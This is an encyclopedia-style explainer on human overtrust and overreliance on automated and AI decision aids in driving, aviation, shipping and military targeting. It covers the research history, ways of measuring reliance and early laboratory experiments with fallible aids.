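# Overtrust in automated and AI systems in transport and the military

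## What overtrust means and where people supervise machines

Overtrust in automation is trust that exceeds what a machine can do in a given situation. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits, and later in cars, on ships' bridges and in military headquarters. In each setting, a person is responsible for the work of a machine that is usually right. The same research also covers the opposite error, in which people reject a machine that would have helped them.

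Suppose a driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and holds its own speed, and has done so without trouble for months. A lorry is standing half across the lane ahead, but the car is not slowing down and may not sound a warning. To prevent a crash, the driver has to be looking at the road, see the lorry, realise that the car should already be braking, and brake, all in perhaps two or three seconds.

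In a second example, an officer approves targets using software that combines drone pictures, intercepted calls and phone locations. The software recommends a house as an enemy command post. Its earlier recommendations mostly proved correct, but this time the tracked phone has changed hands and a family lives in the house. Nothing on the screen looks wrong. The officer would have to notice that nobody has confirmed who carries the phone, or that the newest picture is nine days old. Filling either gap means asking an analyst or requesting another flight while other people wait for a decision. Both cases are invented, but they show how widely the problem varies, since the officer has to request the kind of evidence that the driver can see through the windscreen.

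### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the resulting behavior, in which the person follows the system's advice or leaves it to work without checking.

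Trust and reliance can easily differ. An officer who has an hour to clear twenty recommendations may approve them all without trusting the software much. An operator may also trust a system fully but have no time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Other factors, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill, interfere at each link.

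Overtrust is a fault in a person's attitude toward a system, while overreliance is a fault in their conduct. A person overrelies on a system when they rely on it even though checking it, or deciding otherwise, would give a better expected result. A bad outcome alone does not prove overreliance, because a person who sensibly follows a very good system will sometimes follow it into a mistake.

Whether high trust is overtrust depends on how much supervision the system needs. In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) gave people a nine-item questionnaire, selected the most and least trusting, and put them in a simulated car that needed no supervision on the motorway. One item asked whether they could confidently turn to other activities instead of watching the road. The more trusting drivers watched the road less, which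 was reasonable in that car. If the same people looked at a tablet in a car that requires constant watching, their trust would be overtrust, even if their questionnaire scores were unchanged.

In that experiment, people's questionnaire answers were at least consistent with their behaviour, but this is not always the case. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who used a scale meant to measure a person's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what the scale's name would suggest. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this needs more investigation. The safer conclusion is that anyone who wants to know whether people check a machine has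 to observe their behaviour.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability across situations. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up nine-tenths of its use, and 50% of the time in the remaining tenth. Its overall record is about 90%. A person who expects 90% everywhere is right about the average but badly overtrusts the system in the remaining tenth, where it is wrong half the time. This person lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that varies with the function, the moment and the context. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones.

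Two other terms describe mistakes people make when using a fallible machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking the machine less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, so the term should not be taken to imply laziness.

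The driver who misses the lorry because the car gave no sign of it makes an omission error, and the officer who approves the house because the software recommended it makes a commission error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues write that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while the response to missing advice reflects complacency. This distinction is a useful start, but automation bias and complacency are explanations for the errors, and the same errors can have other causes. A driver can miss a lorry because he is tired, and an officer can check everything available and still be wrong.

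Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overtrust, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give a better expected result. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A remedy for overtrust that only makes people suspicious can therefore leave them worse off. The test of a remedy is joint performance, the accuracy or safety of person and machine together, compared with each alone. Measuring it requires ground truth, the independently known right answer, which experimenters can build into a task but armies often do not have.

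### Where the ideas came from

The founding text is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants by a psychologist at University College London. It starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

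Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to either part. Research on watchkeeping had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write numbers down without taking them in.

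Taking over from an automated system is no easier than supervising it. Manual skill decays without use, and a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over quickly from an automatic controller gets no such preparation.

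Bainbridge's last point is that the plant installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place, it is hard to see what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor's task was impossible. This describes the targeting officer's task almost exactly, but it is too strong as a general rule. A driver watching a road has much more to look at than a row of steady dials, and can judge most of what the car does.

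In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for what people do with automation. Use is switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, commonly because it gives too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse is easy to forget but is probably the most useful of the four categories, because it includes the decision to make a person watch a nearly perfect machine for hours, and whoever made that decision shares the blame for the first driver's crash.

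Lee and See argued that trust in automation should rest on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works, and whether that method suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. They also changed the goal for designers from increasing trust to matching it to what a system can do, since overtrust and distrust are both mismatches.

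### Watching a car, and taking over from one

For cars, the engineering body SAE International sets the standard vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists six levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver assistance |
| 2 | Partial driving automation |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation |
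| 4 | High driving automation |
| 5 | Full driving automation |

The levels are still in use, and PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, explains them to ordinary drivers. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels. It describes the role the design expects of the driver, not what the driver is actually doing. Overreliance occurs when drivers do less than that role requires. For example, a driver who ignores the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

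The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is still driving. SAE International's plain-language chart tells drivers that they "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. The time they have to react depends on the road, and is sometimes only a second or two. Drivers have plenty of information independent of the system, because they can see through the windscreen the same road that the car's cameras do. But they get poor feedback on how reliable the system is. Each uneventful kilometre feels like evidence that it works, even where it would have failed if a lorry had been standing there. For this reason, the 2023 paper *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, not by distance. By that measure,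 someone who has commuted for a year along one easy motorway still has little experience.

At Level 3 the car drives itself within set limits, and the person must take over when it issues a request. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the driver does not have to watch the road, but a licensed driver must always be available. The full text of SAE International's standard uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between monitoring and being receptive. A person can respond to an alarm without having monitored it, and a Level 3 driver only needs to be receptive in this way. After the request the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds". In that time the driver has to look up, work out what is going on and act, without the preparation time that Bainbridge's operator gets by arriving early for a shift. Watching a film at Level 3 is therefore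 not overreliance where the maker and the law allow it, but sleeping through the request would be.

Carmakers have lately been moving back from Level 3 to Level 2 systems. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported in February that BMW would drop its Level 3 option from the 7 Series that spring. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, the option cost 6,000 euros, worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and attracted too little demand. Its successors are more capable Level 2 systems. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW system that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, with automated lane changes that the driver confirms by a glance, and notes that Ford, GM and Rivian are extending hands-free Level 2 to more models. The driver now uses the hands less, at up to about twice the speed, and has to watch the whole time.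 Carmakers' main safeguard is driver monitoring, which uses cameras or wheel sensors to infer whether the driver is attentive. SAE's standard lists over-reliance due to complacency among the problems this monitoring is meant to counter.

### Autopilots, ships and targets

A pilot using autopilot or a ship's officer using an automatic navigation system supervises for much longer and usually has more time to respond. A flight crew may have minutes to sort out a fault at cruising height but only seconds near the ground. A ship's crew can have far longer and still not act in time. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

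Independent information is available on ships and in aircraft, but someone has to compare it with what the automation reports. A ship's officer can check the satellite position against radar, buoys and the depth of the water. A pilot in cloud has only instruments, and some of them may share a sensor with the autopilot. Feedback can also be misleading. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is past controlling. For example, if ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot that holds the wings level keeps the flight smooth, so the pilot may not notice the ice.

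Approving a machine's recommendations is a different job. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends, for example, a target, and a person decides whether to accept it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an early form of this arrangement, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept the final say over weapon release. The paper supports leaving that decision with the pilot. But control over release lets the pilot catch a mistaken identification only if the pilot has some other way to see what the target is.

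An officer in a headquarters may have more time than a driver, from minutes to days, depending on how many recommendations arrive and how fast commanders want them cleared. The information needed to check a recommendation independently may be held by another unit or may not exist. Feedback is poor whether the officer approves or refuses. If the officer approves, the picture of the result may come from the same sensors that produced the recommendation. If the officer refuses, nobody may ever learn whether the refusal was right. A driver who misses a lorry finds out at once, but an officer can be wrong for months without a recorded mistake, which makes it nearly impossible to learn from experience how far to trust the system.

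### When the system is a learned model

Bainbridge wrote about controllers that followed rules an engineer had written. Much of the software people supervise today is a learned model, which developers fit to many examples. S&P Global Mobility notes that Tesla moved early to "end-to-end" driving, in which a learned network turns camera images into steering and speed commands without a series of hand-written steps in between.

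Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A dead sensor often fails this way, because the reading freezes or a warning lights up. But when a learned model mistakes a pale trailer for open sky, or a family's phone for a commander's, its output has the same form as a correct one. The SAE standard reflects this difference. It counts a broken camera at Level 1 as a system failure, which in the standard's example brings up a malfunction message. It does not count a momentary lapse caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature as a failure. The system is working as built, so there may be nothing to trigger a warning.

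Learned models also weaken one of the bases for trust that Lee and See describe. An operator who cannot follow how a system reaches its output can hardly judge whether its method suits the case. Bainbridge anticipated this problem with fast computers in general, and concluded that a machine under detailed human supervision should decide by methods and at a speed that the human can follow, even where that is technically worse. Few developers have accepted this trade-off. Users are left mostly with the system's track record, which covers only situations that have already come up. A confidence score beside each output would help, provided the score falls when the model is wrong.

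A learned model may well err less often than the rules it replaced, but the person supervising it can no longer rely on visible signs of malfunction to notice its errors. A driver can still look through the windscreen and see a lorry the system has missed, but an officer with a well-formed recommendation and no second source has very little reason to suspect an error.

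## Why people over-rely, and how to tell it from sensible reliance

A driver who fails to brake for a stopped lorry may have been reading a message, daydreaming, or looking straight at it. Psychologists have proposed several causes of overreliance, and identifying the right one matters because a remedy for one can do nothing for another or make it worse. Some people miss a system's failure without over-relying on it, because they were sensibly attending to something else or could not have seen the danger in time.

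### The proposed causes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the most developed account, in which complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their limited attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens and the other tasks get done, which makes the next lapse more likely. A visible failure discourages this, but a reliable system produces very few of them. The account also covers the officer with the recommended house, who may look through the picture file without really thinking about what it shows.

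If this explanation is right, people should miss failures mainly when they have other work to do, and catch many more when the automated task is their only one. Practice should not help much, because practice with a reliable system teaches people to look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey did find complacency in experts as well as novices.

A driver could also miss the lorry for nearly the opposite reason, the fading attention that worried Bainbridge. On this account, a driver with nothing else to do will still miss failures, and will miss a larger share of them the rarer they are. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, went further and proposed that attentional capacity itself shrinks when workload falls, so a driver whose car does most of the work would have less attention available when the car needs help. If competing tasks are the trouble, the driver should put the phone away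 and stop chatting, but if the trouble is too little work, the driver may do better with something extra to do, provided it keeps their eyes on the road.

When an officer has an hour, a quiet room and one recommendation to judge, but approves it without opening the file, neither explanation fits and a mental shortcut is more likely. The recommendation is quick to read and usually right, so the officer uses it instead of reading intercepts and comparing pictures, which is slower. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, describes people as weighing the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. People will make some effort to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, but much less to judge the mood of a tweet correctly. This kind of overreliance should fall when checking takes less effort or mistakes have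 worse consequences, but extra time alone should do little to reduce it.

People may also start out believing that machines do not make mistakes. The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues called this belief the perfect automation schema. People who hold it should trust a system highly before they have used it and lose much of that trust after the first error they see, because one error refutes a belief in perfection but barely weakens a belief in 95% accuracy. The same person could therefore go from overtrust to algorithm aversion within a few minutes. Telling people the true error rate in advance should help if this belief is the cause, but much less if they have simply stopped monitoring the system.

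Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. Suppose software reports twelve fighters in a building. An officer then studies pictures that alone would have suggested four, but settles on ten. Forming a view before seeing the advice should reduce this effect. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to judge whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), who reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, report that the original study found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates between the groups. They add that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Accuracy is also an imprecise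 measure of anchoring, because a pull towards good advice does not lower accuracy. Anchoring may still matter in a headquarters, but this experiment gives little reason to treat it as a main cause.

The last possible explanation is diffused responsibility, in which each person in a chain checks less because others are also checking. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of a system's errors will together catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would catch alone. The same thing may happen with a single officer who relies on the software as a first reviewer, assuming that it has already screened out the doubtful cases. If this explanation is right, people should check less as more people join the chain, and check more when they expect to defend the decision personally. Parasuraman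 and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which fits this explanation but also fits most of the others.

### When checking rarely is the right policy

All of these explanations assume that the person checked too little. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers had seldom shown this. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching one instrument cannot watch the others, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real operator checked less.

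In a simple model, a ship's officer checks an automatic navigation system every *T* hours. Each check causes a loss *c* by taking attention from other work. The system fails at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed causes a loss *L*. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the total loss per hour is about *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*)).

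Suppose an officer loses 1 unit for each check and 200 units for each hour a failure goes unnoticed, and the system fails on average once in 100 hours. To minimize the average total loss, the officer should check every hour. If the system becomes four times as reliable, the officer should check every two hours, and the average failure then goes unnoticed for an hour instead of half an hour. An experimenter who saw only the slower detection could easily call it complacency, even though the officer is checking as often as they should.

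*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made roughly the comparison that Moray wanted. The model assigns a penalty to how participants divided their attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks ran automatically. People with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties, which is consistent with complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so. The model's optimum was also the same whatever the automation's reliability, unlike the optimum in the ship example. The ideal rate evidently depends on how heavily the modeller penalises a glance and a missed failure, so Moray's standard is clear in principle but hard to apply outside a laboratory.

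His objection has two further limits. First, a driver bears all the tedium of watching the road but shares the harm from a crash with everyone nearby, so the amount of watching that suits the driver may be too little for the public. Second, occasional checks work only for failures that can safely go unnoticed until the next check. A ship that has drifted off course will still be off course at the next check, but a driver has only seconds to react to a lorry in the lane.

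### Looking without seeing, and seeing too late

Even a driver who watches the road constantly may fail to notice a hazard. People can look directly at an object and not notice it when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes therefore can't establish whether the driver noticed what they looked at.

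Distance also limits when an attentive driver can tell that the car is closing on something. Far away, a stopped vehicle looks much like one moving at the driver's speed, because its image hardly grows. A vehicle of width *W* at distance *d* takes up a visual angle of about *W*/*d* radians. If the driver approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at about *Wv*/*d*² radians per second. Halving the distance makes the image grow four times as fast, so the growth is almost imperceptible for a long time and then suddenly becomes obvious.

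Hoffmann and Mortimer, in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles* (1996), put the threshold at which people can judge closing speed at about 0.003 radians per second. Take a car 1.8 m wide, stopped in the lane, and a driver approaching at 33 m/s, or about 119 km/h. Setting *Wv*/*d*² equal to the threshold gives

*d* = √(1.8 × 33 / 0.003) ≈ 141 m,

which the driver covers in 4.3 seconds. If the threshold is 0.006, as it might be in poor light or for a driver who is thinking about something else, the distance falls to about 99 m and the time to 3.0 seconds. Speed makes matters worse. At half the speed and the lower threshold, the driver would have 6.0 seconds.

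A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 127 m to stop. With the 0.003 threshold, the car stops about 13 m short of the obstacle, but with the 0.006 threshold it hits the obstacle at about 71 km/h. At motorway speed the car covers 13 m in 0.4 seconds, so a driver who pauses for half a second to see whether the car will brake by itself uses up the whole margin even with the 0.003 threshold.

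These figures describe only one cue. Drivers can recognise a stopped vehicle much sooner from its hazard lights, a warning triangle or the odd angle at which it is standing. But without those cues, a late reaction is weak evidence of overtrust, because a driver steering by hand might have reacted just as late. A fair test has to compare drivers with and without automation on the same approach to a stopped vehicle.

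### What good reliance would achieve

Advice raises a different problem, since the person has a recommendation to accept or reject. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the strictest standard, that people should follow advice if and only if it is correct, but add that people often cannot do this. The standard is fine as a goal but unfair as a test of whether somebody behaved sensibly, because it depends on information the person did not have.

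Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, people do best by always following an aid that is better than they are on average and never following one that is worse. Judging case by case helps only when something in the case shows that the advice may be wrong.

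Suppose a person and an aid each choose between two answers, such as "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle". Working alone, the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the aid is right in 18, only the person is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. Always following the aid gives 90% accuracy. A person who could pick the right answer every time the two disagreed would reach 98%, because only the 2 shared errors would remain.

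Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of the aid's correct advice and catches 20% of its errors. Out of 100 recommendations, the reviewer keeps 81 of the 90 correct ones and corrects 2 of the 10 wrong ones. The resulting accuracy is 83%, which is better than the person alone but 7 points worse than the aid alone, even though the reviewer caught some errors. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, rejecting 1% of the correct advice cancels the gain from catching 9% of the errors. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors can reject only about 2% of the correct advice before the aid would do better by itself.

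Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though, and in targeting some are clearly worse than others. Suppose the aid always recommends a strike, and approving a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Approving all 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, does 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm. The same reviewer lets 8 wrong strikes through and blocks 9 right ones, which does 8 × 20 + 9 = 169 units. The reviewer therefore makes the decisions less accurate but also less harmful. The review reduces harm whenever approving a wrong strike is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one, so someone has to set that ratio before anyone can say whether the reviewer relied on the software too much.

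The 98% ceiling assumes that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. If the person is also wrong in every case where the aid is wrong, perfect choosing gives only 90%, and the person adds nothing. A person and a model looking at the same blurred picture may well come close to this. Too large a gap in skill also leaves little to gain. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Guo and colleagues calculated that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition, and that even ideal choices between the person's judgment and the AI's would have done only slightly better.

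### Measuring reliance

Even when a questionnaire asks directly about reliance, the answers are only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

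For supervised driving, behavioural measures include how often people look at the road and how soon they intervene. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) list nine kinds of behaviour that researchers have used as measures, including verification, intervention and delegation, in *Quantifying Calibration*. They plan to measure delegation with a game in which a player can give a robot anywhere from none to all of a sorting job, while the robot's capability varies between 20%, 50% and 80%. This would put reliance and capability on the same kind of scale, although the most sensible share to hand over would still depend on how much the player can sort alone.

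In most experiments on advice, the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the advice or already agreed with it. But many real systems show the recommendation first, and people may treat advice differently after committing to an answer.

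*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures. The table shows the results for the reviewer from the example, assuming the reviewer never abandons an answer the aid agrees with. Under that assumption, the reviewer switches to the aid's answer in 9 of the 18 disagreements where the aid is right and in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Reviewer's score |
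|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid ÷ all cases | 89/100 = 89% |
| Switch fraction (switch rate) | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 15/26 = 58% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers after disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 11/26 = 42% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the aid was right | 9/18 = 50% |
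| Relative self-reliance | Correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 2/8 = 25% |

The agreement fraction makes the reviewer look almost wholly dependent on the aid, but in 74 of the 89 matches the two agreed from the start. The switch fraction excludes these cases, but it counts a switch to a right answer the same as a switch to a wrong one. Accuracy after disagreement reflects worst on the reviewer, who in those cases would have scored 50% by tossing a coin and 69% by always following the aid.

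Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two ratios at the bottom of the table and call the pair the appropriateness of reliance. A perfect score is 100% on both. Low relative AI reliance means people reject advice that would have corrected them, and low relative self-reliance means they abandon right answers after receiving bad advice. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69%.

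Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 30% as serious under-reliance. But they had selected the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time, while participants alone were right about 55% of the time, so anyone who could not tell good advice from bad had little reason to follow it. The ratios show how people responded to good and bad advice, but do not show whether they could have done better.

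When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an officer estimates that 10 people are in a building, sees an automated aid's estimate of 20 and settles on 16, the officer has moved six-tenths of the way to the aid's estimate. This gives the advice a weight of 0.6, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Whether 0.6 is too much depends on how large the officer's and the aid's errors typically are. If their errors are independent and unbiased, and the aid's typical error is half the officer's, the best weight is 0.8, so the officer has relied on the aid too little.

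A single accuracy figure combines how well a person tells wrong advice from correct advice with how willing they are to override advice. Signal-detection theory measures the two separately, treating wrong advice as the signal. Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that a person overrides and *F* the share of correct advice that they override by mistake. Sensitivity, or *d*′, measures how well they tell the two apart and equals z(*H*) − z(*F*), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Bias, or *c*, equals −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], and a positive value means reluctance to override. The reviewer, with *H* at 20% and *F* at 10%, has a sensitivity of 0.44 and a bias of 1.06.

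If a stern warning scares the reviewer into ignoring the aid altogether, the share of the aid's errors that the reviewer avoids rises from 20% to 80%, sensitivity rises to 1.68 and bias falls to zero. A trial that counted only avoided errors would show a large improvement, but accuracy has dropped from 83% to 80%. The reviewer is now much better at telling bad advice from good, but overrides far too readily for an aid that is right nine times in ten. With the same sensitivity, a reviewer who overrode only when very sure would reach about 92% accuracy under the theory's standard assumptions, better than the reviewer or the aid alone, but would still accept about two-thirds of the aid's errors.

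A score for appropriate reliance can also rise when people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. When most advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it raises the share of cases they handle correctly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But the explanations made people more likely to follow advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart.

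Guo and colleagues built their framework to separate these effects. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the choice with the best expected result. They divide the shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

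The reviewer's reliance level is 15/26, or 58%. If the evidence on screen is good enough to settle every disagreement, the ideal level is 18/26, or 69%. If the evidence adds nothing, the ideal level is 100%, because the reviewer should always follow the better party. So the reviewer under-relies on the aid in both cases, but also accepts 8 of its 10 errors, which most researchers would call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in published work, where teams do worse than the AI alone and researchers still blame the people for accepting too much.

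Someone who followed the aid in 15 of the 26 disagreements, as the reviewer did, but chose those 15 perfectly, would score 95%. The reviewer's shortfall from 98% to 83% is therefore 3 points of reliance loss and 12 points of discrimination loss. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide such losses by the most that an ideal pairing could gain over the better party alone, which is 8 points here.

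Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people over-rely on it. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is uncertain because Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal by a method that can overstate it, although a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. If they are right, a warning to trust the AI less would have done almost nothing for those participants, who needed some way to see which of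 its answers were doubtful.

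## Laboratory experiments with aids that fail

The most direct way to find out whether people over-rely on an aid is to give them one designed to fail. In the usual experiment, a participant does a simplified version of a pilot's or commander's job on a desktop computer, helped by a program that reports problems or recommends answers. The experimenter plants the program's errors and so knows the right response to every event. Other participants do the same task without the program, or with one that fails in a different pattern. If the experimenter assigns participants to groups at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the program.

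The four best-known experiments of this kind appeared between 1993 and 2007. They used simple scripted programs as aids, but recent experiments with AI assistants have nearly the same design.

### Missing failures while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a PC-based flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges. An earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

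Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. The program usually corrected the fault itself. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. In one group, the program's reliability stayed constant, with 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) corrected for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes, so both groups met about the same number of failures on average.

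In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ significantly. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating program were catching more than 80% of its failures, while people with the constant program were still missing far more. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that when a machine always performs the same way, people form a view of it early and stop revising it.

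When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. This supports the view that complacency comes from competition for attention, and counts against the idea that idleness alone can cause it, at least within half an hour.

The experimenters told participants to supervise the program, but also that the gauges would be automated and that they should therefore concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. Participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, though, so the instructions alone can't explain why one group caught so many more failures than the other. Moray's objection also applies, because nobody worked out how often an ideal participant would have checked the gauges.

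### Why a more reliable aid can lead to more missed failures

Within the constant group, people with the 87.5% program and people with the 56.25% program did not differ significantly in how many failures they missed, which surprised the experimenters. The experiment therefore does not show that people miss more failures when a system is more reliable. But with only about six people at each level, the experimenters could easily have overlooked a moderate effect.

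There are good reasons to expect people to monitor a system less well when it fails less often. A glance at the gauges is less likely to find anything, and people get less practice at recognising a failure. They may also want stronger evidence before they act, because a strange reading is more likely to be a false alarm. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested people with highly reliable systems and found that trust rose with reliability and that monitoring got worse as trust rose.

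"More missed failures" can mean a larger share of the failures or a larger number of them. Suppose an aid handles 95 of 100 faults, and the person watching catches 70% of the 5 it misses, so 1.5 faults get through. A better aid handles 98. If the person becomes less watchful and catches only 40% of the remaining 2, then 1.2 faults get through. The person now misses a larger share of the aid's failures, but fewer faults get through overall. The better aid would let more faults through than the old one only if the person caught less than 25% of those it missed.

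The same arithmetic applies to the 1993 experiment. If people caught, say, a third of the failures at either level of reliability, they missed about 4.7 every ten minutes with the less reliable program and 1.3 with the more reliable one. The reliability paradox is therefore a poor argument for building a less reliable aid. However, because of the paradox, designers might underestimate the remaining risk if they assume that people will catch the same share of failures after an aid improves.

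### Silence and wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a fallible computer aid with students who had none. The 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, keeping a target centred while they watched a map and some gauges. Over the flights, 100 events called for a response. Half of the students worked without an aid. The other half had a program that announced the events and told them which button to press, but it said nothing about six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the program could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

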